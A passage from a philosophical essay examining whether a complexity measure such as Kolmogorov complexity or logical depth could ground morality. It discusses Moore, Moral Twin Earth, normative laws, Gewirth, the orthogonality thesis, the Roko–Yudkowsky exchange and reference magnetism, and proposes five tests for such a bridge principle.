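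So somebody who thinks that Q grounds morality can accept Hume's Law and add a premise:

$$\text{One ought to do } a\iff\text{no available act produces more } Q \text{ than } a$$

(This ignores ties.) With this bridge principle, the argument about Idris becomes valid. But the principle is normative by Russell's test, because it is false if the superb worlds are ones where people produce less Q than they could, so no theorem about program lengths can entail it. Its defenders need other support, and philosophers have looked for it in at least four places.

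### Making it true by definition

The quickest way would be to say that "right" means "produces the most Q". G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) makes the standard objection, known as the open-question argument. "Bachelor" means "unmarried man", so anyone who wonders whether an unmarried man is a bachelor doesn't understand the words. But someone who knows that repairing the manuscript would produce the most depth can still sensibly wonder whether it is the right thing to do. So "right" doesn't mean "produces the most depth".

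Moore's argument is too strong if it rules out every definition that isn't obvious. In 1936 people could sensibly doubt the Church–Turing thesis, but many experts now treat it as an analysis of what "calculate" had meant all along. They were persuaded partly because very different definitions by Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and partly because nobody found a counterexample.

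The proposals about morality have no comparable support. They conflict even on easy cases, since a preference for short programs ranks a row of zeros above the digits of π and a preference for depth ranks π higher. They also have obvious counterexamples, such as the agonising operation that leaves no trace on the patient. A defender could stipulate that "right" now means "produces the most Q". This would be harmless, but Idris would then need another word for what he meant when he asked whether to stay late.

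### Water, goodness and Twin Earth

An identity can be true without being a definition. People used the word "water" long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and someone in 1700 who doubted it would not have misunderstood the word. Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that we might discover what goodness is in a similar way. On his theory, "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word, which roughly means that our dealings with that property tend to make our beliefs about goodness truer over time. His candidate was a cluster of things that meet human needs, including friendship, health and control over one's own life.

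This would make the open question harmless, but it is hard to see how Q could be the relevant property. People's use of "matters more" has never depended on the length of the shortest program that locates a person. Depth fits our usage a little better, because people do protect old forests and libraries. But they also comfort the dying and apologise for insults, which have little to do with depth. If we apply Boyd's test to our actual use of "good", it seems much more likely to pick out something like welfare.

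Even if Q did regulate our use of "right", there would be a further problem, which Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's story about a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes isn't H₂O. A visitor from Earth would conclude that the locals mean something different by "water", and they would have nothing to argue about. Suppose now that depth regulates the use of "right" on Earth, while welfare regulates it on a Moral Twin Earth. Both planets use the word to praise, blame and decide what to do. A ship from each planet arrives at a burning building with a unique archive at one end and a trapped child at the other. The Earth crew says it is right to save the archive, and the Twin Earth crew says it is right to save the child.

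If "right" works like "water", both crews are correct, and they can agree that it is right-on-Earth to save one and right-on-Twin-Earth to save the other. Most people think the crews really disagree. If they do, "right" does not simply refer to whatever regulates its use in each community.

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the objection, because it puts an epistemic condition on reference rather than relying on just any causal link. *Moral Kombat* defends analytic naturalism, which holds that moral claims are equivalent in meaning to claims about natural facts, and argues that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for it. In its opening example, Sonya and Kano belong to the same community and seem to agree about all the empirical facts, but Sonya thinks that policies promoting gender inequality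 are wrong and Kano doesn't.

These replies may save naturalism, but we can't use them to decide which crew to help. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post, considers asking what each community would think after making its beliefs as coherent as possible. It argues that this test is too weak, because people who start from different moral views can end up with different coherent views. We could instead ask what people with the right sensibilities would think, but then we would already have to know which sensibilities are right. An advocate of depth would have the same problem, since a coherent community could care about archives more than children.

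### A law that connects Q to value

A fundamental law might link producing the most Q to being right, even if "right" doesn't mean "produces the most Q" and the two aren't the same thing. Kit Fine argued in 2002 that there is a special kind of normative necessity, by which natural facts can necessitate moral ones even though the moral facts could, in the widest sense, have been different. Gideon Rosen, who has developed this idea, holds that moral laws combine with natural facts to explain why particular acts are right or wrong, much as laws of motion combine with a ball's position and speed to explain where it lands.

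A law of this kind would be enough for the argument about Idris, because it would make the inference valid and make the amount of Q part of the reason why he ought to stay. But such laws are easy to invent. Somebody could propose that if the third digit of Ω is 1, cruel lies are wrong. Together with the digit's value, this law would entail the correct verdict, and it would have the same form as a serious moral explanation. Somebody else could propose that acts are right when they produce the *least* Q, and this law is hardly longer than the original.

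Physicists choose between rival laws by testing predictions. The only comparable data for a moral law seem to be our judgements about particular cases and about what sort of thing could make an act right. So a law about Q would have to be justified as Ross and Hooker thought their principles should be, by fitting those judgements and making sense of them. The mathematics of Q would help only by making clear which judgements the law predicts.

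On Fine and Rosen's view, the moral laws could also have been different, so there is a possible world exactly like ours in every natural respect where it is fine to torture people for fun. Some philosophers reject this, and they can say instead that the law about Q holds in every possible world. But the law still wouldn't be a truth of logic, as Pigden points out, and its defenders would still need some reason to believe it.

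### What every agent is committed to

We could try to show that every agent has already accepted a moral law, instead of looking for evidence about moral laws. Alan Gewirth made the best-known attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that anyone who acts has purposes, and so must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods. Agents must therefore claim a right to both, and they can't consistently deny other agents the same right. Critics usually attack the step from "I need freedom" to "I have a right to it", because someone can need a thing without having a right to it, as when a burglar needs an unlocked window.

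A similar argument for Q might start from prediction, but it fails even sooner. The argument would be that every agent who learns from experience has to rely on simple hypotheses at some point, so every agent is committed to simplicity and ought to promote it. But an agent can rely on something without being committed to promoting it, as a carpenter relies on hammers without being committed to making more of them.

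The orthogonality thesis also poses a problem for arguments like Gewirth's. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants, so that a brilliant agent and a dim one could both have nearly any final goal. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong supports the thesis with an argument that uses the universal prior. AIXI, which uses this prior to make predictions, pursues whatever reward signal it is given, so the same agent would be equally good at increasing depth and at destroying it. Armstrong adds that if some goal were incompatible with high intelligence, even a highly motivated society with vast resources and a million years could not build an efficient machine that pursued it.

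Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe. So complexity limits which goals an agent can have, but the goal "cause as much pain as possible" is simple enough to fall well below that limit.

The thesis doesn't refute Gewirth, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could be an excellent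 planner. Bostrom accepts that there could be objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and act on. An extremely intelligent agent could still lack something else that full rationality requires. So the thesis leaves open whether every agent *ought* to care about something. It does rule out discovering the correct values by seeing what very intelligent agents want.

### Roko's buttons

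A blogger called Roko avoided this difficulty by starting from means rather than ends. Roko suggested that we adopt the "universal instrumental values", the means that serve almost any goal, as our final goals, because they are more objective than a list of things humans happen to like.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied in *Invisible Frameworks* (August 2008) that no action is literally universal, since for any button there is a possible mind that wants above all not to press it. To say what most possible minds would do, we have to decide how much weight each one gets. (Algorithmic probability could supply the weights, but they would depend on the choice of reference machine.) Yudkowsky was willing to grant some fixed set of weights, but argued that the proposal would then have absurd results. For example, nearly every agent finds it useful to travel, so the proposal would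 imply that Roko ought to drive around with no destination.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that "most agents would do this" is a reason only for someone who already cares about what most agents would do. He compared Roko to an imaginary species, the Pebblesorters, who care only about arranging pebbles in prime-numbered heaps. If one of them wants to build a heap of 91, another can settle the argument by saying "7 times 13". It is an objective fact that 91 isn't prime, but we can understand this and still not mind a heap of 91 pebbles. Roko could see that the Pebblesorters were taking the importance of primes for granted, but hadn't noticed doing the same with universality.

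In the discussion Roko largely agreed, and concluded that the concept of objective morality is nonsense. He conceded more than he had to. Two and two make four even though nobody can persuade a doorknob of it, so a moral principle could also be correct even if some minds would never accept it. Yudkowsky himself still said that Roko's values were wrong and that health and happiness matter. But anyone who says that Q matters has to defend it as something worth caring about, because being objective doesn't show that Q matters any more than it shows that prime numbers do.

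### Words that stick to natural properties

David Lewis's theory of meaning resembles Kolmogorov complexity closely enough that it might seem to avoid these problems. It starts from a puzzle about reference. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before some future date, say 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald that anyone has called "green" so far is also grue, so the puzzle is what makes it true that we have been talking about green things and not grue ones.

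Lewis answered in the 1980s that some properties are more natural than others and so easier to refer to. Perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, are the basic ones in the structure of the world. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the basic ones have to be. "Grue" needs the definitions of green and blue and a date as well, so "green" refers to green. Philosophers later named this effect reference magnetism. In a simplified form, a word refers to whichever property P has the highest score on

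$$\text{score}(P)=k\cdot\text{fit}(P)-\ell(P)$$

where fit(P) is the number of our uses of the word that would be correct if it referred to P, ℓ(P) is the length of the shortest definition of P in a language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties, and k says how much a use counts against a symbol. (Lewis gave no formula.)

ℓ(P) is very like K(P) with one reference machine singled out. Lewis thought that the world determines which properties are perfectly natural, regardless of what anyone prefers. If so, nobody can make "grue" simple by adopting a language that has a short word for it.

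Even with a list of natural properties, the length of a definition can still depend on the choice of grammar. In a language with signs for "and" and "not", "p and q" takes three symbols and "neither p nor q" takes five (not p and not q). In a language whose only connective is "neither–nor", "neither p nor q" takes three symbols and "p and q" takes seven, leaving out brackets. Theodore Sider has extended Lewis's idea to logical words, so one connective might be more natural than another, but it is hard to imagine what would make it so.

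### Could "right" be magnetic?

In 2006 Mark van Roojen used reference magnetism to answer the Twin Earth objection. If one of the properties that roughly fit both communities' moral talk is much more natural than the rest, then both crews at the burning building refer to it when they say "right", even if one of them misapplies the word, so they really do disagree. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed the idea in 2016. They think that realists must explain why words like "ought" keep the same reference across such different communities when words like "water" do not, and that magnetism is the most attractive explanation.

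The pull must be strong enough that "right" refers to the same thing in both communities, but not so strong that it refers to something absurd. Suppose each community has made 1,000 judgements using "right", and the word has three candidate referents: acts that maximise welfare, acts that keep faith, and acts that increase the number of 1s in a description of the world. Maximising welfare fits 900 of Earth's judgements and 700 of Twin Earth's, keeping faith fits 700 of Earth's and 900 of Twin Earth's, and increasing the number of 1s fits half of each by chance. The table gives the scores for two values of k.

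| Candidate | Length | Earth, k = 25 | Twin Earth, k = 25 | Earth, k = 1 | Twin Earth, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 5,000 | 17,500 | 12,500 | −4,100 | −4,300 |
| Fidelity | 5,300 | 12,200 | 17,200 | −4,600 | −4,400 |
| Counting 1s | 40 | 12,460 | 12,460 | 460 | 460 |

When k is 25, the communities refer to different things. When k is 1, they both refer to 1s. With these figures, no value of k makes both refer to welfare. On Twin Earth, welfare fits 200 fewer judgements than fidelity and 200 more than counting 1s, so the penalty for length would have to outweigh 200 judgements when welfare is compared with fidelity, but not when it is compared with counting 1s. That is possible only if the definition of fidelity is nearly twice as long as that of welfare.

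The figures are invented, and a defender could exclude counting 1s by arguing that nobody could use it to guide action. But the example shows why many defenders don't want to measure the naturalness of moral properties by length. A definition of kindness in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long. *Knowledge, Eliteness, and Alternative Theories*, a chapter on moral realism, proposes instead that the natural or "elite" properties are those that appear in the generalisations of true theories. A moral property could then be elite however long its physical definition was. This seems more promising, but it no longer resembles Kolmogorov complexity, and we would need to know which moral theory is true before we could tell which moral properties are elite.

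According to the chapter, there are also likely to be several elite properties. Ethical theorists ask which acts are right, how the world should ideally be, and which principles people with limited reasoning ability should use. If there is a true theory about each of these questions, each theory will have its own elite property. Idris then couldn't use naturalness to decide which property to follow when they conflict.

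*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) explains the stability of "wrong" without relying on naturalness in this way. It appeals to what makes an interpretation of a thinker correct, together with assumptions about what is actually right and wrong. It may well be a better account of why the two crews disagree, but it starts from those moral assumptions, so nobody could use it to derive them from Q.

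Matti Eklund raises a more general worry in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Many realists want reality itself to favour some ways of acting over others. Suppose another community has a concept that guides its decisions just as "right" guides ours, but refers to something else. Each community would do what is right in its own sense, and both would be describing the world correctly. It is unclear what more would make reality favour our way of acting over theirs. Eklund explores the idea that concepts with the same role in guiding decisions must refer to the same thing, which would make such a community impossible.

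But Clarke-Doane argues that even if there were no rival properties, we would still have to decide whether to be guided by the one that was left. Magnetism may explain how two crews can argue about whether to save the child, but it can't settle the question for them.

### Five tests

None of this shows that a bridge from Q to morality is impossible. It does suggest what a successful one would need.

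1. The result should survive a change of reference machine. Anyone can build a machine that gives a favourite theory a one-digit program, and even Lewis's language of natural properties left the grammar open. If a defender wants to privilege one machine, the reason can't be that it gives the answers the defender likes.
2. The quantity should select one ranking of outcomes. A law that tells Idris to produce the most Q and a law that tells him to produce the least differ by little more than a minus sign, so something has to favour the first.
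3. The ranking should fit our firm moral judgements, or explain away the ones that it contradicts, because a law linking Q to value has no other evidence. To explain a judgement away, we might show that people make it only when it serves their interests. It isn't enough to point out that the judgement conflicts with Q.
4. The quantity should explain why the right acts are right. The law about the third digit of Ω gives the correct verdict on cruel lies, and it fails this test completely.
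5. The quantity should give agents a reason to act, which is more than the Pebblesorters' primes do for us.

The fifth test should not require a quantity to move every possible mind, since nothing will if the orthogonality thesis is true. Nor should it require a quantity to settle what to do. Clarke-Doane argues that no fact can do this, and he rejects the objection that knowing what we ought to do just is settling what to do. If "settling" describes a fact, he says, we can describe a rival kind of settling that favours the opposite act, and must choose between them. If it expresses a commitment, then the commitment, rather than any fact, ends our deliberation. He may be right, but then welfare and fidelity would fail the test along with Q. A fairer test is whether someone who fully understood the quantity would see something in it worth acting on.

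Participants in a LessWrong discussion of moral realism used this thought experiment. Suppose morality comes from a set of stone tablets, and somebody notices a line at the bottom saying that it is good to torture babies for its own sake. Would you start torturing babies? The same question arises if the source is the mathematics of cooperation, or Q. If a computer-checked proof showed that torturing one particular child would increase Q more than any other act, on every reference machine, would you torture that child?

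A realist may answer that torture would be right if someone proved that it is right according to Q, but that no such proof exists. Perhaps none could exist, since if torture is wrong according to Q, that is a mathematical necessity. But until someone has done the calculation, the realist needs another reason to be confident that torture is wrong according to Q. If that reason is the conviction that torture is wrong, then we are using the conviction to judge Q, and Q doesn't support the conviction. If the realist has no such confidence, then people who accept Q as the source of morality must be prepared to torture if Q implies that they should.

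One participant thought that the question makes no sense when we ask it about suffering, because supposing that suffering might turn out to be good in itself is like supposing that you might turn out not to be conscious. Others in the discussion doubted this, and it is open to dispute. But nobody could say the same about Q, because we can describe the proof without contradiction. A utilitarian also has to accept that torturing a child would be right in some imaginable emergency, and many people think this is a serious objection to utilitarianism. But the utilitarian can at least justify the torture by the greater suffering it would spare other children, whereas the person with the proof can only cite a number.
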